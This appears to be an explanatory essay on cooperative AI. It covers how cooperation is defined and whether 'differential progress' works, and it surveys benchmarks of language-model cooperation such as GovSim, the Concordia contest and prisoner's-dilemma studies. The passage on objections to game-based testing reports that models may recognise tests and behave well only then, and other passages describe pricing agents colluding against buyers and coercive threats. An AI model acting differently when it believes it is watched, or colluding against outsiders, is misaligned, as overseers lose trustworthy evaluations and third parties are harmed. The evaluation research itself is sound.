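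Adding up people's payoffs requires comparing welfare between them. Rose's choices can show that she prefers one outcome to another, and her choices between gambles can show how strongly, relative to her other preferences. But none of her choices can show whether a point for her is worth more than a point for Bill. Whoever adds up their payoffs has to get that comparison from something other than their choices, for example by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to both.

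Maximising the product of gains avoids the comparison. With Rose's larger payoffs, the second agreement still has the higher product, by 36 to 24, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is just as stable. Stastny and colleagues note that people who want this stability usually think welfare can't be compared between persons, whereas maximising the sum assumes that it can. But under the product rule, improving the available options can leave one party worse off, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, adding a third option can change the choice between two others.

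A rule that disregards the size of Rose's payoffs also disregards need. If she wanted the money for medicine and Bill wanted it for a new cap, most people would think this relevant, but the product of gains couldn't take it into account. The product does depend on each party's fallback, so the party who can more easily walk away gets the better deal. If Bill had another offer worth 4, his gains would be 4 or 1, and the product would favour (8, 3), by 4 to 3.

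Researchers can often put off comparing different parties' welfare by looking for Pareto improvements, which don't require the comparison, or by scoring each game on its own scale. A regulator can't use either approach to determine whether a cartel's profits outweigh its customers' losses.

### Fair agents that fail to agree

Suppose Bill and Rose send software agents to negotiate for them. Bill's agent insists on the highest total payoff, and Rose's insists on the best result for whoever does worse. Both rules are impartial in principle, but the agents reach no agreement, and Bill and Rose each get a payoff of 2. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* points out that this can happen even if everyone's payoffs are fully transparent, because one side may see an outcome as exploitation when the other considers it fair.

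Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They argue that research on mixed-motive settings had largely missed it because the usual test games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have a single outcome that everyone recognises as cooperative.

To show the difference, they trained pairs of learning agents in four games, then tested agents with partners from other training runs. Two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, had one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two had several. In one of these, a lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Maximising the sum of payoffs favours Bach, while maximising the worst-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky.

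Agents from separate runs typically cooperated in the first two games. In the other two, they did slightly worse with partners from other runs trained on the same welfare function, and much worse with those trained on a different one. In a lopsided version of the coin game, some agents punished a partner's impartial behaviour as defection because the partner was following a different norm from the one they were enforcing.

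Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent first checks whether its partner is following a different function from its own. If so, it picks again at random from its set, and it punishes only real defection. With this change, coordination failed only if the two agents' sets shared no function.

Flexibility has a price, however. An agent that accepts two welfare functions will end up using whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. Suppose Bill's and Rose's developers can each make their agent rigid or flexible, and that two flexible agents settle on each agreement half the time:

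| | Rose's agent is flexible | Rose's agent is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Bill's agent is flexible | 6.5, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Bill's agent is rigid | 8, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a game of Chicken, because each developer wants to build the rigid agent provided the other doesn't. A developer can also choose a principle of fairness because it suits the client. Bill gains from an agent that aims for the highest total, and Rose gains from one that aims for equality.

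The experiment covered only two-player games in which the agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and the researchers wrote the sets of welfare functions by hand. Impartiality rules out some demands. No impartial rule would favour (1, 11) over (15, 10), so a player who insists on (1, 11) can't plausibly appeal to fairness. But there are reasonable arguments for both (8, 3) and (5, 5).

### A promise and a threat

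Coercion, the last downside on the list, means getting something from someone through threats or force. Dafoe and colleagues point out that it draws on the same skills as cooperation, such as understanding other agents and making credible commitments.

Bill promises to hand over his cap if, and only if, Rose hands over hers. Once she had done so, he would prefer to keep both, so the promise works only if he can bind himself to keep it. Now suppose he can also destroy something worth 4 points to Rose, losing 1 point himself. He binds himself to do this unless she gives him her cap for nothing. Rose gets 0 if she complies and 1 − 4 = −3 if she refuses, so she complies. If she refused, Bill would prefer not to carry out the threat, because he would lose a point and gain nothing, so the threat, like the promise, works only if he can bind himself to it.

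| What Bill commits to | Bill | Rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The promise | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The threat | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Bill does best with the threat. The threat also raises the total payoff from 2 to 5, so anyone who measures joint welfare by the sum of payoffs has to accept that a successful robbery improved it. A definition that requires Pareto improvements avoids this result, because Rose's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

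Threats can also distort the fairer-looking rules. In the choice between (8, 3) and (5, 5), Bill might threaten to cut Rose's fallback from 2 to 0. The product of gains would then favour (8, 3), by 18 to 15, even though Bill had added nothing to either agreement.

One can't simply remove coercion from the skills that agents learn, since cooperation often depends on it. A legal contract works partly because each side accepts punishment if it breaks its word. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *7 Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its course for newcomers, makes a similar point about social norms, which work only if somebody can penalise those who break them. It concludes that essentially every capability for influencing others is "dual-use", meaning people can use it for good or ill.

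### Does "differential progress" solve the problem?

The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to this danger with a policy of "differential progress". It wants to support research that advances cooperative capabilities faster than dual-use ones. Its course compares this to developing seat belts before fast cars.

The policy's safety depends on how one defines a cooperative capability. The foundation defines it as one that increases social welfare in a wide range of environments. Favouring such capabilities is good almost by definition, but it is unclear whether any skill qualifies. Testing a skill would require a list of environments, a list of the people whose welfare counts and a rule for combining their welfare, so the problems raised by the cartel and the two agreements apply to this policy too.

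The Cooperative AI Foundation has been open about this difficulty. At a seminar in its *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for differential progress but said that we need to define and measure it to know whether it is happening. The course says that what differential progress would look like in practice "does not yet have a clear answer". The foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, asks for work on how far differential development is possible. The foundation also funds Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop ways of measuring coercive capabilities, some of which cooperation also requires.

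Dafoe and colleagues suggest some skills and tools that might favour cooperation, such as a contract that several parties must sign rather than a commitment that one party makes alone. This would stop Bill's robbery, since Rose would never sign an agreement to give him her cap for nothing. But Bill could get round it by signing a contract with a friend, under which he owes the friend a large sum if he fails to carry out his threat against Rose. It also wouldn't protect the customers of a cartel, because the sellers can sign a contract to collude without them.

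In the worst case, every improvement in an agent's ability to make promises would equally improve its ability to make threats. Nobody could then advance the first ability faster than the second, so differential progress on capabilities would be impossible. Developers could still try to influence how agents tend to use the ability. A platform could enforce promises but not threats, and a funder could delay research that seemed too dangerous. These measures may well work, but they control how people and agents use a skill instead of favoring good skills over bad ones. They would also fail against anyone who retrained an agent or moved it to another platform.

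Dafoe and colleagues offer a different defence, proposing that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. They argue that cooperation directly helps those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. They add that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than smaller rivals.

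The argument about cancelling depends heavily on skill being "widely shared". In the pricing experiments, all the skill was on one side, and the buyers had no agents that could bargain or organise a boycott. Equal skill doesn't help either if both sides use it to do damage. Dafoe and colleagues reply that destructive abilities often deter their owners, and cite the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. But that is only one history, and it may have been lucky. The evidence from larger groups is also hard to interpret, because the groups that survived may include some that conquered their neighbours. Dafoe and colleagues offer the claim as a hypothesis, and it should be treated only as one.

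Tilli's EA Forum post gives a more modest defence. She agrees that these capabilities are potentially dangerous but says people outside cooperative AI are developing them anyway. She therefore sees the field as an effort to study them and promote their beneficial uses, rather than to advance each one. If she is right, refusing to study commitment or persuasion achieves little. But her argument also removes the main reason for funding work that only makes agents better at them. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether each proposed project is likely to happen without its support.

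### Two ways to repair the definition

One could repair the definition of cooperation by counting the welfare of everyone affected. The price-fixing sellers would then not count as cooperating, because total welfare falls by 2. This fits the foundation's mission, which refers to "the benefit of all", and keeps "cooperative" as a term of praise.

But this repair makes it hard to tell whether anyone is cooperating. Almost every useful deal hurts somebody. If a baker and a miller find a cheaper way to make bread, a rival baker may lose customers. Requiring that nobody loses would exclude their deal, while allowing gains to outweigh losses would require comparing different people's welfare. Whether agents count as cooperating would also depend on facts unrelated to their behavior. Two groups of pricing agents could act identically and earn the same profits, yet only one might count as cooperating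 because its customers were richer and minded the price less.

Alternatively, one could keep "cooperation" neutral and judge it separately. Tewolde, for example, uses the word for outcomes that benefit the players within a game, then says that anyone evaluating a larger system must also ask who benefits and who is harmed. The classification of multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion also treats cooperation as neutral, since collusion is cooperation that people don't want. According to the foundation's course, there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

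The neutral usage is better for research. The same skills and mechanisms support a swap of caps and a cartel, and a researcher who wants to break up cartels needs to know what holds them together. Under the neutral usage, a seller who undercuts the others is a defector among the sellers, even though buyers benefit. If everyone's welfare counted, undercutting would be the cooperative act, and "cooperation" would no longer describe how the sellers treat one another.

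The weakness of using "cooperative" neutrally is that most people don't hear it as a neutral word, and Dafoe and colleagues chose the name partly because it conveys a social purpose. A company could truthfully advertise its pricing agents as highly cooperative, and a test that measured only the players' gains would support the claim. Researchers who use the word neutrally therefore need to report the players' gains and the effects on outsiders separately, for instance as +6 for the players and −8 for outsiders, because readers may disagree about how to weigh them.

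Definitions of cooperation also have to specify who the players are. Buyers deal with sellers and could easily count as players. The pricing experiments leave them out only because a formula does the buying. The claim that the sellers cooperated with one another is clear enough, but whether the market as a whole was cooperative depends on whether buyers count as players.

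## How is cooperation measured, and what do the tests show?

The simplest way to measure cooperation is to have an agent play Bill and Rose's game many times and count how often it hands over the cap. This counts every handover as cooperation, whatever the agent's reason and whatever the two players end up with. A tester could instead add up both players' points, or check whether a whole group avoids a disaster. Each method uses a different definition of cooperation, so an agent can do well by one and badly by another.

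### Keeping a lake alive

GovSim, the test in which language models share a fishing lake, measures how the group fares as a whole. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put five copies of one model in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents decide privately how much to catch, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit.

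If the stock is *h*, the largest total catch that doesn't shrink it is the largest *x* for which

2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*,

which is half the stock. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Small excesses add up quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons, the stock falls from 100 to 80 after one month and to 40 after two, and in the third month they empty the lake. The pasture and pollution versions use the same arithmetic.

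A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the underlying definition of cooperation, which is to keep extracting the resource without depleting it. Each model had 15 runs, five in each setting. GPT-4o succeeded in eight, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six, while most of the others never succeeded. Groups of the small model Llama 3 8B used up the resource in the first month.

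These failures may not be due to selfishness. A sole owner of the lake who wanted to catch as many fish as possible over the year would also have to leave half the fish in the water each month. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models, without any group discussion, how much to catch, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Accuracy on this question accounted for 92% of the variation in how long each model's groups lasted. Larger models would probably do better on almost any test of ability, so the correlation doesn't single out one skill, but it is good evidence that a GovSim score depends heavily on competence.

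The researchers also told the agents the level of catch above which the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. They call this hint universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?", and it lengthened survival by four months on average. It may have helped more by giving the models the sustainable limit, which they struggled to work out, than by prompting moral reasoning.

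The survival rate also doesn't show how a group survived. In another experiment, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the catch became much less equal. A run in which the four agents caught less to offset the newcomer's overfishing would still have counted as a success.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the fishing simulation, where each agent needs seven units of fish a month to survive. The agents can propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a month, enough for four of the five agents. Only one of 40 groups in that setting got through all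 12 rounds without anyone starving.

Letting the models reason at length raised this to 11 groups, all of which succeeded by removing members. Starting each group with a treasury of 100 units instead also raised it to 11, and in ten of those groups all five agents survived. Both sets score 27.5% because Rehm's main measure counts starvation but not exile, and Rehm points out that the equal scores hide this difference. Anyone who thinks cooperation must benefit every member would score the two sets very differently.

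### More reasoning, less giving?

Reasoning helped Rehm's groups survive, but several researchers have found that it makes models less likely to give something up for others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that reason step by step before answering with models from the same companies that don't. Each model made 100 choices in a prisoner's dilemma and 100 in a four-player public goods game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

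| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

The models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the number of reasoning steps for a single model. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered at once, but in only 33% when it worked through 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". So the extra steps may have introduced a selfish goal as well as more thought.

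In this public goods game, each point a player contributes gives each of the four players half a point. Keeping the point is therefore the dominant strategy in a single round, and a model that reasons its way to that choice has understood the game. A lower cooperation rate here is evidence that the model will give up less for others, but not that it is worse at finding mutual gains.

Behavior that earns a model more than its partners can still leave the whole group worse off. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, and withheld the number of rounds partly because the models' training data might have included the idea that cooperation pays in repeated games. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but the more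 copies of o1 a group contained, the less the group earned.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added punishments and rewards. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common pool. In every round, the copies could choose a group that allowed members to spend further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. The prompt gave them no goal. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason step by step, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

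But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, and its results show how much the choice of measure matters:

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 |

o3-mini was most cooperative at high reasoning effort when measured by contributions, but least cooperative when measured by joint welfare. At that effort, it earned less than the 40 tokens each agent would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains much of this. Each act of punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the agent being punished, and o3-mini's ratio of punishments to rewards was highest at high effort.

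Newer results also count against a general rule that reasoning reduces cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time with and without extended reasoning, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the two rates were 26.5% and 28.5%. The company that built a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's reasoning ability.

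### The partners behind a percentage

Affonso found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's table, the models knew they would play ten rounds. They saw random letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect".

The percentages aren't fully comparable, because the models met different partners. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as the copier. Nine larger ones, including Opus, played only the fixed strategies, and only once in each pairing. Opus cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner had defected, so its overall rate would be very high among cooperators and very low among defectors. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after a partner had cooperated, so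 different partners would hardly have raised its rate. But the difference in partners could explain part of the gap between Haiku's 40% and the 69% to 72% of Anthropic's larger models.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also reports that cooperation depends on the partner. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners but 18% of the time with extortionate ones. A partner's good reputation raised cooperation too, but by much less.

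An average over ten rounds can also hide what a model does in the last round, when nobody can punish it any more. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. Opus cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, whereas people usually do so 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what Opus would do if someone pointed out that it had nothing to lose by defecting.

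### Unable or unwilling?

Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried to separate inability to cooperate from unwillingness. In their experiment, ten copies of a model hold different pieces of information and need one another's pieces to complete tasks. Agents keep the pieces they share, so they lose nothing by helping. A simple program that always asks, always shares and always submits finished work completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

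Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system sends every request, an agent only has to answer, so poor results suggest it is withholding information. When the system answers every request, an agent only has to ask and submit, so poor results suggest it can't do the job. The table compares each model with the simple program.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
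|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

By this analysis, o3 could do the work but didn't share, while GPT-4.1 mini had trouble with both. Across the eight models tested, general ability was almost unrelated to performance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

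The result for o3-mini is puzzling because the model answered 95% of the requests it received in normal play but did much worse when the system sent requests automatically. Automation sends a request to every agent that holds a missing piece, so the problem may have been the number of messages rather than reluctance to share. Yadav and colleagues have separate evidence of reluctance. They analysed 8,807 private notes and attribute weak models' failures more to deliberate choices than to misunderstanding, though they acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may rationalise its choice rather than cause it.

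### The Concordia contest

A developer who knows the game and the partners in advance can build an agent to suit them. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, was designed to prevent this. Its forerunner, Melting Pot, is a 2021 test for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It separates the environment (the rules and dynamics of the interaction) from the co-players, and tests agents in the environments they trained in but with unfamiliar co-players. For Concordia, Smith and colleagues adapted this approach to agents that act through language, and also varied the environments. A program called the game master decides the outcome of each action an agent attempts.

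A scenario consists of an environment *E*, a mode, and a strategy *ρ* for the background players, which the organisers supply. In resident mode, most of the players are copies of the tested agent. This tests whether the agent's cooperation remains stable among cooperative partners and withstands uncooperative ones. In visitor mode, most are background players, and the tested agent has to recognise and fit in with their way of cooperating. An agent with a sensible but unusual convention might do well as a resident and badly as a visitor.

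The contest used five environments. Before anyone submitted an agent, the organisers tagged each environment with the skills they expected it to require:

| Environment | The problem | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs want to meet, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
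| Haggling | Merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Workers choose between striking for higher wages and earning today's wage | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Persuasion, negotiation |

All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small language model with nine billion parameters. The 25 teams wrote only the surrounding code, which determines what the model reads and remembers. Using the same model stopped richer teams from winning with a better one, but it also means the contest compared ways of using one small model from 2024.

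Teams first practised on public scenarios and received feedback. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with new settings and co-players. They ranked the agents by Elo rating, a system used in chess that rates players by comparing them with one another. Raw scores weren't comparable because each environment had different randomised settings. The best five or six agents (the paper gives both numbers) then played in scenarios with one another to decide the winner. Three other ranking methods agreed on the top three agents.

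Because a ranking doesn't show whether even the winner was any good, Smith and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that 0 was the theoretical minimum in each scenario and 1 the maximum. The average agent scored 0.43, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" supplied for comparison. Testing on hidden scenarios also revealed that the agents may have been tuned too closely to the practice scenarios, where several participants reported that their agents had done much better.

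Agents scored about 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the worst agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues conclude that agents struggle most with persuading others and enforcing norms.

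The tags support this conclusion only weakly. Persuasion appears in every environment except haggling, so a low score for persuasion could just mean that haggling was easier for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Only the reality show and labour action involve discouraging antisocial behaviour. With 14 scenarios and five environments, it is hard to separate the effect of a skill from other differences between environments.

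### Deciding in advance what counts

Before the contest, the organisers classified the strategies in each environment as cooperative or non-cooperative. An agent's score depends on the proportion of players in the scenario who play jointly cooperative strategies. Smith and colleagues say this avoids the problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's. An agreement between Bill and Rose can count as cooperation even if no one has settled whether (8, 3) is better than (5, 5).

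It also builds the organisers' own definition into the score. In labour action, the workers gain if enough of them strike, and one who keeps working for the day's wage counts as defecting. But the boss, who is also a character in the story, has to pay the higher wages. Workers who jointly withhold their labour to raise its price are acting similarly to the sellers who jointly raised theirs. Many people would approve of the strike and condemn the cartel, and there are reasonable grounds for that, such as the workers' greater need. But this depends on a judgment about whose welfare matters more, which the organisers made when they designed the environment.

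Deciding which choice counts as cooperative seems harmless in the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone agrees on the answer. Designers have to make more of these decisions as scenarios become more realistic. If they published them, readers who disagreed with a decision could recalculate the scores.

### Objections to testing with games

Researchers began working on large-scale tests soon after chatbots became popular. Alan Chan, Maxime Riché and Jesse Clifton published *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* in March 2023. Cecilia Tilli lists it and GovSim among the experiments that gave language models classic cooperation problems. In her 2025 proposal for the Cooperative AI Foundation, she argues that good behaviour in such experiments is not enough to be confident of good behaviour in real situations.

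Her first objection is that the games are too simple to generalise from. But making them more complex makes it harder to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. This is already difficult in GovSim, even though its rules fit into a paragraph.

She also objects that models respond to details unrelated to the game's structure. In Rehm's experiment, one sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared the strategies models produced when asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral ones. Neutral strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with each other 88% of the time, and aggressive ones less than 1%. Following instructions is useful in a model, but a tester who reports only one of these figures has mostly measured the effect of the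 prompt.

Some sensitivity to test conditions is reasonable. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most of the nine models tested always defected in a prisoner's dilemma when told that their partner was 0% similar to them, always cooperated at 100%, and switched somewhere between 60% and 80%. The payoffs never changed, but similarity can matter to an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. The length of the history shown to a model can also matter, though in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma 3 12B almost always cooperated in a public goods game whether it saw none of the past rounds or 80 of them. In some other games, models that answered without reasoning gave very different results from one run to the next.

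Descriptions of the classic games were probably in the models' training data, which makes this worse. Affonso replaces the words "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters but keeps the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, which a model may well recognise.

Tilli's third objection is that a model may cooperate because it is bad at strategy. If it hasn't noticed that it could gain by defecting, we can't infer from its cooperation what a more capable successor would do. This objection was stronger for the models of 2024 than it is for current ones. When Tewolde and colleagues told newer models to maximise their own points, nearly all of them defected, so those models could evidently find the selfish choice. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the last round also looks strategic. The objection still applies to long or complicated interactions, where the selfish choice is harder to find.

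Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Tilli cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 that suggest this happens, and she thinks the risk is especially high when a scenario looks nothing like the work that language models normally do. Running a fishing village is one such scenario. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score well on every method described so far, and better scoring rules wouldn't expose it.

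### One property at a time

Tilli proposes testing instead for the separate properties described earlier, such as trustworthiness or the ability to predict others. She cites the finding that universalisation helped GovSim's groups to survive as an example of how a property can affect interactions. For measuring how far an agent has a property, her example is a set of questions that test how well language models reason about decisions.

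Testers who measure one property at a time can use many different tasks. To find out whether an agent keeps promises it would gain by breaking, they could give it a delivery deadline, a secret to protect and a shared budget. If it kept its word in all three, the result would be unlikely to depend on the wording of any one task. Each task could also be fairly simple and close to ordinary work, which would make it harder to recognise as a test. Testers could also track whether a property becomes stronger or weaker as models become more capable.

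This last use matters because Tilli doesn't expect language models' present motives to persist. Developers currently train them to be helpful and harmless, and she thinks this reveals little about future agents trained for other purposes. A low tendency to threaten others might disappear once companies train agents to win negotiations.

Testers still need to choose partners for the agent when they measure the interactive properties in *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, and the results may again depend on that choice. Tilli's own main doubt is that a missing or misunderstood property could undermine the rest of the analysis.

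For this reason, she would keep scenario tests but use them to check predictions. Suppose separate tests show that five agents keep their promises, can calculate a sustainable catch and aren't easy to exploit. A researcher might predict that they will agree on a fishing limit and stick to it. If the fish stock collapses anyway, the separate tests missed something, perhaps a willingness to confront an agent that overfishes. Either result helps test the researcher's explanation of cooperation.

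### What a valid measure would have to show

A valid measure of cooperation should respond to changes in who gains and who loses. Suppose that handing over the cap loses Bill a point and gives Rose nothing. An agent that cares about Bill, Rose or both should now keep the cap. If it hands the cap over anyway, it is probably following a habit, and its apparent generosity in the original game is less impressive. Now suppose instead that handing over the cap would help Rose and lose Bill nothing. An agent that still kept it would be withholding help for no gain, as some models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment seemed to do.

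The measure should also carry over to other partners. An average such as Opus's 71.5% applies only to the mix of strategies it faced. Its separate rates after cooperation and after defection are more useful, because someone who knows the new partners can use them to predict roughly how often it will cooperate.

The hardest requirement is that scores predict behaviour outside the test. Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand any less in bargaining games. Willingness to cooperate in one kind of game may therefore not reflect a general trait, and a company that chose a negotiating agent by its prisoner's dilemma results could be misled. A direct check would be to score several agents, let them trade in a real market like the one Anthropic ran for its employees, and see whether those with higher scores secured larger gains for both sides.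 Neither GovSim nor the Concordia contest included such a check.

Testers would have to repeat such a check whenever developers replaced a model, because an upgrade could greatly change how a company's agent negotiates. In Affonso's results, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% to 57% over several generations of Google's Flash models.
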